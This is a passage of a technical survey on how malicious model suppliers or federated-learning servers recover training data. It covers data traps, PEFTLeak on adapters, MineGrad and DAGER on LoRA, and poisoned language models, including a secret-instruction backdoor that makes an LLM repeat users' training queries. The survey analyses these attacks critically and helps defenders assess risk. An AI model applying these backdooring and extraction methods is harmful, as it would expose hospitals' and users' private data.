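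Jammed traps do more damage in a transformer than in a simple network because they keep activating and send large gradients through layers that the useful features also need, which can ruin the model. Feng and Tramèr therefore used fewer traps (or families of traps) than there were classes. Even so, with 16 families and 50 classes, the chance that all 16 close is only about 72%. The published transformer results come from runs in which the model stayed useful, so they do not show how often a first attempt succeeds. Feng and Tramèr argue, reasonably, that a victim whose fine-tuning failed would presumably try again with other settings.

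The yield is also small, at sixteen questions, or about 0.3% of the 5,452 in the training set. A supplier who wants more can drop the families and let each trap catch a single image patch. This makes the model more robust and could expose parts of thousands of images. In a test on pet photographs, some captured patches showed a dog's face.

### How far the result extends

All the reconstruction experiments used full fine-tuning for classification, on small public datasets. Some of the training settings probably also helped the attack. The victim used plain gradient descent, whereas people usually fine-tune transformers with AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's steps according to its past gradients. With AdamW, a very large gradient does not produce the correspondingly large step that a trap needs to close. The victim also turned off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables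 parts of a network during training. The transformer's pre-trained layers had a learning rate 500 to 2,000 times that of its new final layer. Feng and Tramèr call this typical, but many practitioners do the opposite and give the untrained layer the larger steps.

The victim was also a single organisation, not a federation. In federated averaging, each hospital trains its own copy of the trap, and the server averages the copies. If the trap activates at only one of five equal hospitals, the average still contains that hospital's image, because the weight and bias changes both shrink to a fifth and their ratio stays the same. However, these smaller changes may not fully close the trap. If it activates at several hospitals in the same round, the average contains a blend of their images.

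A rough calculation suggests that blends would be common. It assumes that the 3,000 images are spread evenly over the five hospitals, that p stays at 0.001, and that each hospital goes through all its images before the server averages, as Tupper and Gagné's simulated hospitals did. The chance that exactly one hospital has an image that activates a given trap is then about 20%. Making the traps less sensitive could raise that chance, but only to about 41%. For a single organisation with the same images, about 92% of traps would catch one image cleanly, before allowing for those that jam.

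A supplier working with the server would avoid this problem if it could see each hospital's update before averaging. It could also still read its traps after many local steps, which normally blend the inputs in an update. So a data trap may be more dangerous in a federation when the supplier and the server collude.

### Later work on text generation and LoRA

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to models that generate text. A malicious server plants a full-size adapter beside the embedding layer. The adapter turns each training text into one long vector and assigns it to one of 2,000 neurons. As in binning, the neurons divide up a projection of the input, but a special activation function makes each neuron respond only within its own narrow band. A text therefore updates one neuron instead of every neuron whose threshold it exceeds.

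These neurons do not close themselves, but they stay readable because the client goes through its data only once and two texts seldom fall in the same band. Each neuron therefore usually receives a single gradient, which also avoids the problem of AdamW blending gradients from successive steps. The AdamW update still loses some information because it keeps the sign of each number in the gradient but not its size.

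In the experiments, the server targeted a client with 800 texts and recovered between 53% and 80% of them, depending on the model, the dataset and the training method. The recovered texts were nearly perfect with plain gradient descent, while those from AdamW kept the gist but had many words replaced with similar ones. The adapter barely affected the model's usefulness, because it adds the same number to every entry of an embedding and layer normalisation then removes it. In tests on GPT-2, the attack changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

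A supplier acting alone could not use this method unchanged. The experiments assume that the server reads the combined update after one pass through the data, but a supplier would have to wait while further passes activated the same neurons again. The client also has to accept an unusual activation function. The layer that stores the texts must be full-size, because a low-rank layer would blur them, but Shi and colleagues used LoRA in the rest of the model with almost no effect on recovery. Sami and colleagues do read data from LoRA matrices, but in their attack the server supplies malicious ones. Nobody appears to have made a self-closing trap work in LoRA matrices that the client initialises.

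### When the supplier can only send queries

Feng and Tramèr show that a supplier can sometimes recover a trap's contents without seeing the finished weights. The supplier queries the finished model with inputs that are zero except at one position, and varies the number there until the trap switches on. The value at which it switches on equals minus the bias divided by the weight for that position. Repeating this for every position gives all the weights up to a common factor, which is enough to read out the captured example. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, the full attack took fewer than 10,000 queries.

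This attack would be hard to use against a real service. A trap is closed when no valid image can activate it, so the supplier has to send invalid ones, such as images with negative brightness. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block them. The supplier also needs to see the model's numerical scores. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated the method only on a small fully connected network.

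Feng and Tramèr found it easier to answer the narrower question of whether a particular record was in the training data. This is called *membership inference*, and the attacker must already have the record. Revealing membership can still do harm, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same disease. The supplier plants a unit that activates only on the target record. If the record is in the training data, training changes the weights connected to that unit, and the model's output for that record shifts noticeably. This works even with a frozen backbone, because the frozen layers can contain the unit that detects the record while the weights that change are in the trainable final layer. Feng and Tramèr also used the method to show that DP-SGD can leak nearly as much as its formal guarantee allows.

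### Attacks that exploit memorisation

Neural networks memorize some of their training data even without traps, and they tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. The attacks below strengthen this tendency. They never divide one gradient by another, so they are not gradient inversion, but they matter here because a supplier can carry them out by changing the model once.

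Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, improve membership inference for records that the supplier chose in advance. For CLIP, a model that links images and text, the supplier trains the model to do badly on those records. Fine-tuning then corrects the errors on the records in the victim's data and leaves more of the error on the others. For language models, the supplier instead makes the model memorise all the target records first. Fine-tuning reinforces the ones the victim has, and the model gradually forgets the rest.

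The main measure is the share of training records the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 1% of records that were not in the training data. On ImageNet, the corrupted model raised this share from 19% to 50%. On a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with personal details mixed in, it rose from 5% to 87%, though the experimenters had repeated each personal record ten times, which makes records easier to detect. In a test on hospital notes containing invented patients with rare diseases, the share rose from 2% to 93%. The attack also exposed records from the same source that the supplier had not targeted. It was weaker under LoRA, where the share rose from 2% to 33%.

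The attack in *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) does not require the supplier to know the target records in advance. The supplier prepares the model on auxiliary data, choosing its starting point to suit how the victim decides when to stop training. If the victim trains for a fixed number of passes, the model starts closer to the point at which it memorises examples. If the victim stops when performance levels off, the model starts further from that point, which should prolong training. The supplier can encourage either stopping rule in the instructions published with the model.

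Adapters leaked relatively little when Liu and colleagues started from an honest model, but the corrupted model removed much of that advantage. Because most of the weights are frozen, the supplier has more influence over how the small trainable part behaves. In membership inference tests at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 8 times as many training examples in Enron emails as fine-tuning an honest GPT-2 did, and 131 times as many in PubMed medical papers. The attack also helped to extract text. When the victim had released a redacted copy of its emails, the supplier could pick out three of the hidden addresses, even though the victim had trained with a large amount of protective noise.

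The most productive attack on this list, from *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, uses a secret instruction that makes a language model repeat its training queries. The supplier trains the model to do this on the supplier's own data, but after fine-tuning, the model produces the victim's queries instead. The supplier also includes a common opening word for the query, such as "What" or "Give", and samples many outputs for each word.

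In realistic tests, the supplier recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when it knew all the opening words. Some of these queries would have leaked even without the corruption. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the same instruction extracted 9.1% of them from an uncorrupted version and 39.6% from a corrupted one. The corrupted models did as well as uncorrupted ones on general tests, and the attack still worked when the victim used LoRA.

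The attack relies on fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict users' queries as well as the answers to them. Hugging Face's popular TRL library did this by default when the experimenters tested it. A client could presumably prevent most of the extraction by training only on the answers, although the answers might still leak in other ways.

In 2024, Feng and Tramèr described the concurrent attacks by Wen and Liu and their colleagues as easier to carry out than their own but less devastating. The 2025 results make that comparison look different. A data trap can store an exact copy of an image, whereas a language model may invent a plausible query that nobody wrote. But the secret instruction recovered thousands of examples through an ordinary chat interface, while Feng and Tramèr's traps recovered dozens from weights the supplier had to obtain.

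| Attack | What the supplier sees | What it recovers | Gradient inversion? | Works with a frozen backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | Finished weights | Whole training examples | Yes | Not as designed |
| Feng and Tramèr, trap contents by query | Numerical scores | Whole examples from a small network | Yes, after recovering the weights | Not as designed |
| Feng and Tramèr, planted unit | Numerical scores | Whether a record was present | No, but it uses the same kind of planted unit | Yes |
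| Wen and colleagues | Numerical scores | Whether a record was present | No, memorisation | Yes, but less well |
| Liu and colleagues | Loss on chosen texts | Whether a record was present, and some text | No, memorisation | Yes |
| *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* | Ordinary answers | Training queries | No, memorisation | Yes |

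## Does it survive when the backbone is frozen and only adapters are trained?

Feng and Tramèr's data traps are in weights that the client trains, so they capture nothing if the backbone is frozen and the client trains only adapters. A malicious server can still extract images from the adapters' gradients if it also controls the adapters. Sami and colleagues demonstrated this with PEFTLeak, an attack named after *parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (training only a small part of a model). It recovered more than 80% of the image patches in batches of 32 small photographs. However, the attack requires the server to remove almost everything that makes the backbone useful.

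### Why freezing looked like a defence

A client sends no gradients for frozen weights, so the attacker can use only adapters of at most about 64 neurons instead of layers of 3,072. At one image patch per neuron, that is too few even for 32 tiny photographs cut into four patches each, which would need 128 neurons.

The location of the trainable weights also seemed to help protect the input. *MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradients of a network's first layers reflect the input most directly. By the time an image reaches a typical adapter, earlier layers have transformed its patches and mixed them together.

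Early measurements supported this view. In *FedPETuning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran an early optimisation attack on 128 text examples using the language model RoBERTa, and compared full fine-tuning with four methods that train only a small part of the model. The four methods reduced the attack's precision, the share of recovered words that were really in the text, by an average of 40.7%. They concluded that rebuilding text from so few parameters was intractable. With adapters, each client also sent 60 times less data, and the average test score fell by only 0.7 points.

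But the number of trainable parameters did not predict the leakage. Adapters leaked the most of the four methods, even though prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors as input to the attention layers, sent about five times as many numbers to the server. Zhang and colleagues suspected that adapters "remember" inputs more easily because they process inputs in separate layers. The attacker in their study was also passive.

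### Carrying the image to the adapters

Sami and colleagues ran their main experiments on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks that splits images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each block has two adapters, one after the attention layer and one after the fully connected layers. An adapter can reveal a patch only if the patch is still recognisable when it reaches the adapter. PEFTLeak therefore alters the frozen backbone so that every layer passes the embeddings on almost unchanged.

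The server first replaces the position vectors with random ones whose entries are much larger than the numbers that describe the image. Any two of these vectors are nearly *orthogonal*. This means that their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is small compared with the dot product of either vector with itself. For vectors with 768 random entries, as in ViT-B/16, the product of a vector with itself is typically about 28 times as large as its product with another. The other layers then need only simple changes:

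- The server can undo layer normalisation with one fixed factor, because the position vectors dominate the embeddings and all have nearly the same average and spread.
- Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on those whose dot product with it is larger. Each token's product with itself is by far the largest, so the average is almost exactly the token itself.
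- The fully connected layers apply GELU, which distorts negative and small values. The server adds a large constant beforehand, which moves every value into the range where GELU hardly changes it, and subtracts the constant afterwards.

Some information from the patches must still reach the classifier, because a patch that doesn't affect the prediction has no gradient. *MineGrad*, a later attack on LoRA by Sami and colleagues, passes it on by making the last block average all the tokens.

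### Selecting one position

The near-orthogonal vectors also let a neuron respond to a single position in the image. Let xₜ be the embedded patch at position t and pₜ the position vector, so that the adapter receives xₜ + pₜ. The server gives a neuron the weights pₜ and the bias −pₜ·pₜ − c. For the patch at position t, the neuron computes

pₜ·(xₜ + pₜ) − pₜ·pₜ − c = pₜ·xₜ − c

so it activates when pₜ·xₜ is above the threshold c. For a patch at another position s, it computes

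pₜ·xₛ + pₜ·pₛ − pₜ·pₜ − c

Here pₜ·pₛ is comparatively small and pₜ·pₜ is very large, so the result is far below zero and the neuron stays inactive.

Suppose the position vectors are (10, 10) and (10, −10), whose dot product is zero. A neuron for the first position has weights (10, 10), and with a threshold of 2 its bias is −200 − 2 = −202. If the patch at that position is (0.3, 0.1), the adapter receives (10.3, 10.1), so the neuron computes 204 − 202 = 2 and activates. A neuron with the same weights and a threshold of 6 computes 204 − 206 = −2 and does not activate. If the patch at the second position is (0.5, 0.4), the adapter receives (10.5, −9.6), so the neuron with the threshold of 2 computes 9 − 202 = −193 and does not activate.

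The attack then sorts patches into bins between neighbouring thresholds. If a bin holds only one patch, the server recovers (10.3, 10.1) and removes the position vector to get (0.3, 0.1). It then reverses the step that turned the patch's pixels into an embedding. In ViT-B/16, an embedding has as many entries as a patch has colour values, so it has room for all the pixels.

### Adding up small adapters

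An adapter with 64 neurons has only 63 gaps between neighbouring thresholds, so PEFTLeak continues the same series of thresholds in other adapters. Sami and colleagues assigned five adapters, or 320 neurons, to each position. If 32 patches fall at random into 320 equally likely slices, each has about a 91% chance of being alone in its slice, compared with 61% for the 64 slices of a single adapter.

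Each adapter must leave the embeddings nearly unchanged, or the next adapter would receive distorted patches. An adapter adds its output to the embedding, so the server sets the weights of the adapter's final layer close to zero. They cannot be exactly zero, because then no gradient would reach the neurons that hold the thresholds. Tiny weights are enough, since their scale cancels when the server divides one gradient by the other.

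The server uses the first attention layer to give patches from the same image a shared tag, as in *Decepticons*, so that it can group them.

### How much the attack recovered

Sami and colleagues counted how many patches they could recover from the adapter gradients that the client computed over a batch of images. All results below are for adapters with 64 neurons.

| Images | Patches per image | Batch size | Patches recovered |
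|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32 | 85.9% (110 of 128) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 128 | 72.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 16 | 32 | About 81% |
| ImageNet | 196 | 8 | 90% |
| ImageNet | 196 | 32 | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 196 | 64 | 62.6% |

The recovered CIFAR-100 patches had an average structural similarity of 0.88, where 1 is an exact match. Recovery worsens as batch size grows because more patches share a slice. When Sami and colleagues tried a standard optimisation attack on the adapter gradients, it reconstructed none of the images in the batches they tested. Freezing most of the model stopped that attack, as Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest, but not one in which the attacker prepared the model in advance.

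Badiya and colleagues later ran PEFTLeak on CIFAR-10. Their reconstructions had a structural similarity of 0.80 for a single image and 0.59 for a batch of 32. In large batches, PEFTLeak kept more of the images' structure than their own attack on LoRA did, although the two attacks targeted different kinds of trainable module.

Larger patches are harder to recover. An embedding of 768 numbers can hold only a quarter of the colour values in a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and recovery on TinyImageNet dropped to 20.2% with patches of that size. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels beforehand raised recovery to 79.6%, but at a lower resolution.

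Narrower adapters may not protect a client, because the server can recover an image over several rounds. Sami and colleagues tested a width of 8 and recovered a single patch of an example image in the first round. The server then changed the thresholds each round to target other slices, and it had the whole image after five rounds. This relies on the client training on the same image each time. If the client draws a new batch every round, the server would collect fragments of many images and complete few of them.

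### What the attacker must control and see

PEFTLeak depends on four things:

- one chance to alter the backbone before the client downloads it;
- control of the adapter weights that the client receives;
- auxiliary data, from which to set the thresholds;
- a view of the victim's own update.

The auxiliary data are probably the easiest to get. pₜ·xₜ roughly follows a bell curve, so the attacker mainly has to estimate its centre and width. How closely the auxiliary data match the target data still seems to matter, though. Shi and colleagues set the thresholds in a similar way in their attack on language models. When the target was a set of medical questions and answers written for the public, their attack under plain gradient descent recovered 42% of the texts with thresholds tuned on hospital records, but 24.5% with thresholds tuned on general-knowledge questions.

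In the first round, the attacker needs to send only the shared initialisation, which includes the adapters' starting values as well as the backbone. If the five hospitals took both from the same corrupted source, anyone who saw their first updates and knew how the model had been prepared could recover training data from them. An otherwise honest server could do this without altering anything. But a supplier who corrupts only the backbone could not use the attack as designed, because the hospitals would start with ordinary adapters that lack the thresholds.

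How much of an image the first round reveals depends on the image's size. With five adapters per position, ViT-B/16 can cover four positions per round. That is all of a CIFAR image but only a quarter of a TinyImageNet one, so Sami and colleagues needed four rounds for TinyImageNet, or two with a 24-block transformer. An ImageNet image has 196 positions, so ViT-B/16 would need 49 rounds at the same rate. The attacker could need fewer rounds by using fewer adapters per position, but more patches would then share a slice.

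After the first round, the attacker needs control of the server to target new positions or slices and to keep the thresholds in place, since the client's training changes the adapters. When Badiya and colleagues ran PEFTLeak through a full course of federated averaging, both its reconstructions and the model's accuracy fell to zero as the planted weights changed. That test seems closer to an attack by a supplier who plants the adapters once than to one by Sami and colleagues' server, which can send new malicious values every round.

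### What the corrupted backbone gives up

Sami and colleagues measured how many patches the attack recovered, but not how well the corrupted model classified images. It is very unlikely to classify them well, because a vision transformer recognises an object by combining patches through attention and building more abstract features in each block, and PEFTLeak replaces nearly all of this with copying. The client's adapters would have to learn the task almost from scratch, with very little capacity and hardly any way to combine patches.

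Feng and Tramèr's corrupted transformer kept more than half of each embedding for useful features, but PEFTLeak uses the entire embedding to carry the image. So the hospitals would probably find that their model did little better than guessing, and comparing it with any ordinary pre-trained model would expose the problem.

The server cannot easily hide the damage to the model by restoring normal weights in the next round, as it could under full fine-tuning, because clients download the backbone once and keep it frozen. Freezing helps the attacker by preventing training from disturbing the altered layers, but it also preserves the damage throughout training. Sami and colleagues concede in *MineGrad* that a malicious pre-trained model may harm training. They reply that nobody monitors a phone while it trains overnight, but this is much less convincing for hospitals that intend to use the resulting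 model.

PEFTLeak is therefore most plausible as a quick attack on the first few updates, before anyone evaluates the model. This may be enough for small images, because one round can expose most of a batch.

### Attacks that keep the model useful

An attacker can avoid corrupting the backbone by placing an adapter at the front of the network, where the inputs have not yet passed through any block. Shi and colleagues do this in the attack on text described earlier. Their attack barely affects the model's usefulness but needs a full-size adapter, which for Llama 3.2 takes up about 200 megabytes, less than 3% of the model's size. So the limit of 64 neurons protects clients only if they insist on narrow adapters.

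Dabholkar and colleagues restrict training further, to the *classification head*, the last few layers, which turn the backbone's features into a prediction. Their server can choose the backbone but avoids crude changes such as layers that copy their input. It uses a backbone trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image, because images are easier to reconstruct from such a backbone's features. It also trains the head so that different images in a batch leave separate traces in the gradients. The server recovers each image's features from those traces, then searches for an image that would produce them.

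Dabholkar and colleagues report accurate reconstructions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet regardless of batch size, for several kinds of network, including a vision transformer. Their search is slower and less exact than reading pixels directly from the gradients. But the backbone still extracts real features, so a client would have much less reason to reject it than to reject a PEFTLeak backbone.

For text, a server may not need to corrupt anything. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on uncorrupted models with frozen backbones. The server uses the gradients of an adapter placed directly after the embedding layer to test which words in the vocabulary the client used. It then assembles those words into sentences and checks the sentences against the gradients of adapters deeper in the model. With batches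 of up to 128 texts, the reconstructions scored above 99 out of 100 on ROUGE, which measures overlap in words and word pairs. The method works because the server can test every word in a language model's finite vocabulary. There is no comparable list of image patches, so the result does not carry over directly to the hospitals' slides.

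## Does it survive under LoRA?

A malicious server can also recover training data from LoRA updates, at least when the data are short texts or small images. The server needs a different method from the one that works on adapters, because LoRA has no neurons that activate on only one input.

Write a token's embedding y as a row of numbers. A layer with LoRA computes

yW₀ + yBA

B shrinks the embedding to r numbers, and A expands these back to full length. (Some papers use the two letters the other way round.) If bₙ is the nth column of B, its gradient is

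∂L/∂bₙ = Σₜ εₜₙyₜ

where εₜₙ is the rate at which the loss changes as the nth of the r numbers rises for token t. This is a weighted sum of the client's tokens, just like the weight gradient of an ordinary neuron. In an adapter, however, an activation function follows the neuron, so a server can choose thresholds that make εₜₙ zero for every token but one. LoRA has no activation function between B and A, so every token usually contributes to every column. It also has no bias, so the server cannot find the scale of a token by dividing one gradient by another.

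LoRA's usual starting values hide even more. B starts with random numbers and A with zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. While A is zero, small changes to B don't affect the output, so the first gradient for B is zero.

### Testing every word in the vocabulary

*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov et al., 2024) uses such sums without separating them. The attacker is a passive server, and the model is unaltered. In full fine-tuning, every column of the gradient for an attention matrix is a weighted sum of the client's token embeddings. If there are fewer tokens than numbers in an embedding, these sums cover only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. This part is the gradient's *column space*. The embeddings of the client's tokens lie inside it, and the embedding of any other word almost certainly lies outside. The server therefore computes the embedding of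 every word in the vocabulary, at every position if necessary, and keeps those that lie inside.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers and the client's two tokens have embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of the two, the third number equals the first plus the second. A candidate word with the embedding (1, 1, 1) breaks this rule, so the client did not use it. If the client had a third token that broke the rule, every possible embedding would be a weighted sum of the three, and the test would accept every word.

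The server finds the order of the tokens by repeating the test at the second attention layer. In GPT-2 and Llama, each token attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the server can build a sentence one token at a time and discard any partial sentence that fails the test. On Llama-2, which has 4,096 numbers per embedding, the attack reconstructed batches of 128 short texts almost perfectly. On GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per embedding, the word-overlap score for film reviews fell from 98 out of 100 for batches of 32 to about 3 for batches of 64.

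Under LoRA, the rank r replaces the embedding length as the limit. The gradient for B has only r columns, so if the client has more than r tokens, the columns cover only part of the space the tokens span. The test then rejects words the client did use. At rank 1, for instance, the server might see only (2, 1, 3), the sum of the two tokens above. Neither token is a multiple of that sum, so both fail the test.

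Petrov and colleagues tested LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where their attack scored about 95 out of 100. They used a rank of 256 and first trained the model for three passes through the data, because some of LoRA's usual starting values are zero. They call a rank of 256 standard for Llama-2, but most LoRA ranks are 64 or lower. At a rank of 8, the attack could handle at most eight tokens in a whole batch, fewer than most sentences contain. It also needs a list of all possible tokens, so it cannot recover the hospitals' slides.

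### How *MineGrad* singles out one token

*MineGrad*, the LoRA attack by Sami and colleagues, overcomes both limits by tampering with the model. The server has the same powers as in PEFTLeak, their earlier attack on adapters. It again makes the blocks pass the embeddings on unchanged, except for the last block, which averages them.

The server replaces the position vectors with new ones that reserve two entries of the embedding for each position. In that position's vector, one entry is a large number c and the other is −c; both are close to zero in the other position vectors. Because c and −c cancel, all the embeddings have nearly the same average and spread.

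The server also reverses the usual LoRA initialization. It sets B to zero and puts a single 1 in each row of A, with zeros everywhere else. BA is still zero, so LoRA has no effect on the output at first. But the gradient for B is now nonzero, because a small change to column bₙ would add a small amount to one entry of every token's embedding. The server chooses the entry that equals −c in its target token's embedding.

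Layer normalisation then separates the target from the other tokens by dividing each embedding by its spread. Moving −c slightly closer to zero reduces the target's spread, so the division makes its other large entry, c, a little larger. The other tokens are almost zero in the chosen entry, so a small change there hardly affects their spread. For a token with values u and v in the two entries, the effect is proportional to −uv, which is about c² for the target and close to zero for the rest.

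The server still needs to know the scale. It sets the classification head so that the c entries of all the target tokens feed one class through large weights, and the model gives that class a probability of almost 1 for any input. Feng and Tramèr's data traps also overwhelm the classifier in this way. For a single training example, the gradient is then

∂L/∂bₙ ≈ K(s − l)(xₜ + pₜ)

Here xₜ is the target's word embedding and pₜ is its position vector. K is a constant the server can calculate, s is the probability of the favoured class, and l is 1 if the example belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. For an example from any other class, s − l is almost exactly 1. The server divides the gradient by K, subtracts pₜ, and finds the word whose embedding is closest to the result.

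### Four tokens from two blocks

Suppose a client trains on the text "biopsy found no cancer", treated as four tokens, with rank 2 and c = 10. The first column of B in the first block targets "biopsy", whose position uses the first two entries of the embedding. The word embeddings also add small numbers.

| Token | First entry (u) | Second entry (v) | Weight in the sum (−uv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| biopsy | 10.3 | −9.9 | 101.97 |
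| found | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| no | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| cancer | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The gradient for this column is therefore almost a scaled copy of the embedding of "biopsy". The second column does the same for "found", using the third and fourth entries. The rank is 2, so B has only two columns in the first block. But this block passes all four embeddings on unchanged, so the two columns of B in the second block can target "no" and "cancer".

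The number of tokens the server can read depends on the rank times the number of available blocks. A 12-block model has 11 available because the last block does the averaging. At rank 4, that gives 44 columns, and the server can get more by also using the LoRA matrices attached to another part of the attention layer.

The size of the embedding also limits how many positions *MineGrad* can keep separate. Transformers divide each embedding among several *attention heads*, which work in parallel, and *MineGrad* needs two entries per position within each head. In RoBERTa-base, one of the language models tested, each head has 64 entries, enough for 32 positions. Beyond that, positions share entries, so a long document or an ImageNet photograph with 196 patches would probably need a different layout.

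### When the example belongs to the favoured class

If the client's example belongs to the favoured class, s and l are both about 1 and the gradient vanishes. The server infers the label from the empty update and favours a different class in the next round. A data trap jams in the same situation, but this attack loses only one round, provided the client trains on the example again.

The equation also affects batches in a way that Sami and colleagues do not discuss. It applies to each example separately, so only examples outside the favoured class contribute to the gradient. The five hospitals sort slides into two classes, so a server that favoured "no metastasis" would receive information only about slides that show a metastasis, which are probably the more sensitive ones.

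### What the attack recovered

Sami and colleagues tested *MineGrad* on five collections of short texts, including news items, restaurant reviews and questions. In the main test, each client trained on one 16-token text with a LoRA rank of 4, and the server used four blocks. They compared the reconstructed texts with the originals using BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. On both metrics, a score of 1 is a perfect match.

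| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large | 0.98–1.0 | 1.0 |
| BERT-base | 0.98–1.0 | 1.0 |
| BERT-large | 0.73–0.82 | 0.91–0.94 |

The attack used the same settings for every model, so tuning them for BERT-large might improve the result on that model. The attack also worked on GPT-2, recovering more than 99% of the tokens.

Lowering the rank did not protect the client. With a single block, recovery improved as the rank rose, but several blocks at rank 2 worked as well as one at rank 16. In a comparison on 16-token texts, the attack by Petrov and colleagues deteriorated sharply once the rank fell below 16, while *MineGrad* still worked at rank 4. The two attackers have very different powers, so the comparison mainly measures how much a server gains by tampering with the model.

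Longer texts were harder to recover. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the share of tokens recovered fell from 100% at 16 tokens to 79% at 32. With a longer text, each column contains small remnants of more tokens. The embeddings in an ordinary pre-trained model also lie close together, so a small error can match the wrong word. The server can improve recovery by replacing the model's word embeddings with ones that are further apart.

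For images, Sami and colleagues used a vision transformer and compared the reconstructed images with the originals using LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look, where zero means no difference. The average was 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100, and the published examples are close to the originals.

### Batches of text and batches of images

PEFTLeak can separate examples in a batch because its thresholds sort them into different bins. *MineGrad* has no thresholds, so for a batch of M texts, the column that targets the third position contains the average of the M words in that position.

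A server can still recover the individual words from this average if it knows the vocabulary. It replaces the model's word embeddings with random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal to each other. It then takes the dot product of the average with each word's embedding and keeps the M words with the highest values.

| Texts in the batch | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8–99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8–91.1% |
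| 32 | 60.2–66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6–52.2% |

A rough calculation shows why large batches are difficult. With 768 numbers per embedding, a word in the batch scores about 10 standard deviations above the typical absent word when M is 8, but only about 3.5 when M is 64. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about a dozen absent words would score that high by chance.

These percentages also overstate how much readable text the server gets. The search produces a set of words for each position, but not which third word goes with which second word. The server would have to work out the sentences another way, such as by using a language model to pick the combinations that make sense.

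Images have no vocabulary to search, and Sami and colleagues report no results for batches of images. If a hospital trained on 32 slides at once, the server would apparently get the average, at each position, of the patches from slides outside the favoured class. So *MineGrad* looks much less dangerous for hospitals that train in batches than PEFTLeak, which recovered most of the patches in batches of 32 images.

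### Changes to the training method

Several common training choices made little difference to the attack on text. After one step with Adam or the closely related AdamW, the update keeps mainly the signs of the gradient's entries. These were enough to identify the right word, and the server still recovered every token in 16-token texts. Image recovery would presumably suffer more, because the server cannot match the signs against a list of known patches.

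Letting the client also train the word embeddings and layer normalisation did not interfere with the gradients for B. Recovery stayed at 100% on three models and at 93% to 95% on BERT-large. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer, changes s − l only a little and had no effect on 16-token texts.

Dropout disrupted the attack more. Sami and colleagues tested a version that randomly blocks connections between tokens in the attention layers. It can also block a token's connection to itself, which the copying depends on. Blocking 10% of connections reduced recovery to 92–95%, and blocking 40% reduced it to 58–63%. A client would normally choose a dropout rate for accuracy, so any protection is a side effect.

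### Could a supplier plant it in advance?

As with PEFTLeak, a supplier could put everything needed for the first round into the shared initialisation, which here means the backbone, the starting values of the LoRA matrices, and the classification head. *MineGrad* suits a supplier better in that it has no thresholds to tune and so needs no auxiliary data.

Corrupting the backbone alone would again not be enough. The hospitals' own software would initialize LoRA in the usual way, so the first gradient for B would be zero. Later gradients would be nonzero, but A would no longer select the entries the attack relies on.

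In a federation, though, the server normally sends out the LoRA matrices, so clients might not initialize them. A client that checked only whether BA was zero would find nothing wrong. To detect the tampering, it would have to notice that the zeros were in the wrong matrix and that the other matrix held a few 1s instead of random numbers. Unusual starting values can also be legitimate. SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning, uses them to speed up training.

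A supplier who saw only the finished weights would be worse off. The first step writes a token into each targeted column of B, but the column stays open to further updates, whereas a data trap would close. Each later batch therefore adds its own tokens on top.

The corrupted model, like PEFTLeak's backbone, is useless for its official purpose. It also starts by predicting the same class for every input with near certainty, so the loss is enormous whenever that class is wrong. Sami and colleagues say they make no attempt to preserve accuracy. They argue that the attack needs only one early round, when accuracy is low anyway, and leave a stealthier version to future work. But a hospital engineer who looked at the first few loss values would probably stop the run.

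### Larger language models

*MineGrad* has not been shown to work on models with billions of parameters. The design also does not work directly on Llama, which has no position vectors to replace. Llama represents a token's position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, so an attacker would need another way to mark each token.

Recent attacks on larger models use other methods. Shi and colleagues avoid the rank limit by storing the text in their full-size adapter. *ReCIT*, which *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) evaluates, tries to recover personal details instead of whole texts by combining words extracted from the gradients with what the model has memorised. In that evaluation, it found fewer details as the batch grew from 2 to 128 texts, both with LoRA and with the other fine-tuning methods tested.

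An attacker may not need to run the server. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), one of ten clients in a federation using rank-16 LoRA sends harmful updates that make the shared model leak other clients' secrets. The targets were 100 medical forms containing social security, credit card or phone numbers. The attack raised the extraction rate to between 86% and 100% on every model tested. It exploits memorisation rather than inverting gradients, so the limit of one token per column does not apply.

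Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) return to the passive server in *FedSpy-LLM* and try to extract more information from a low-rank gradient. They explain that a gradient of rank r constrains an embedding in only r directions, so guesses that differ only in the other directions fit equally well. For Llama-2 at a rank of 16, that would leave 4,080 of 4,096 directions unconstrained. Their attack searches for embeddings that reproduce the client's gradient and penalises any part of a guess that lies in the unconstrained directions.

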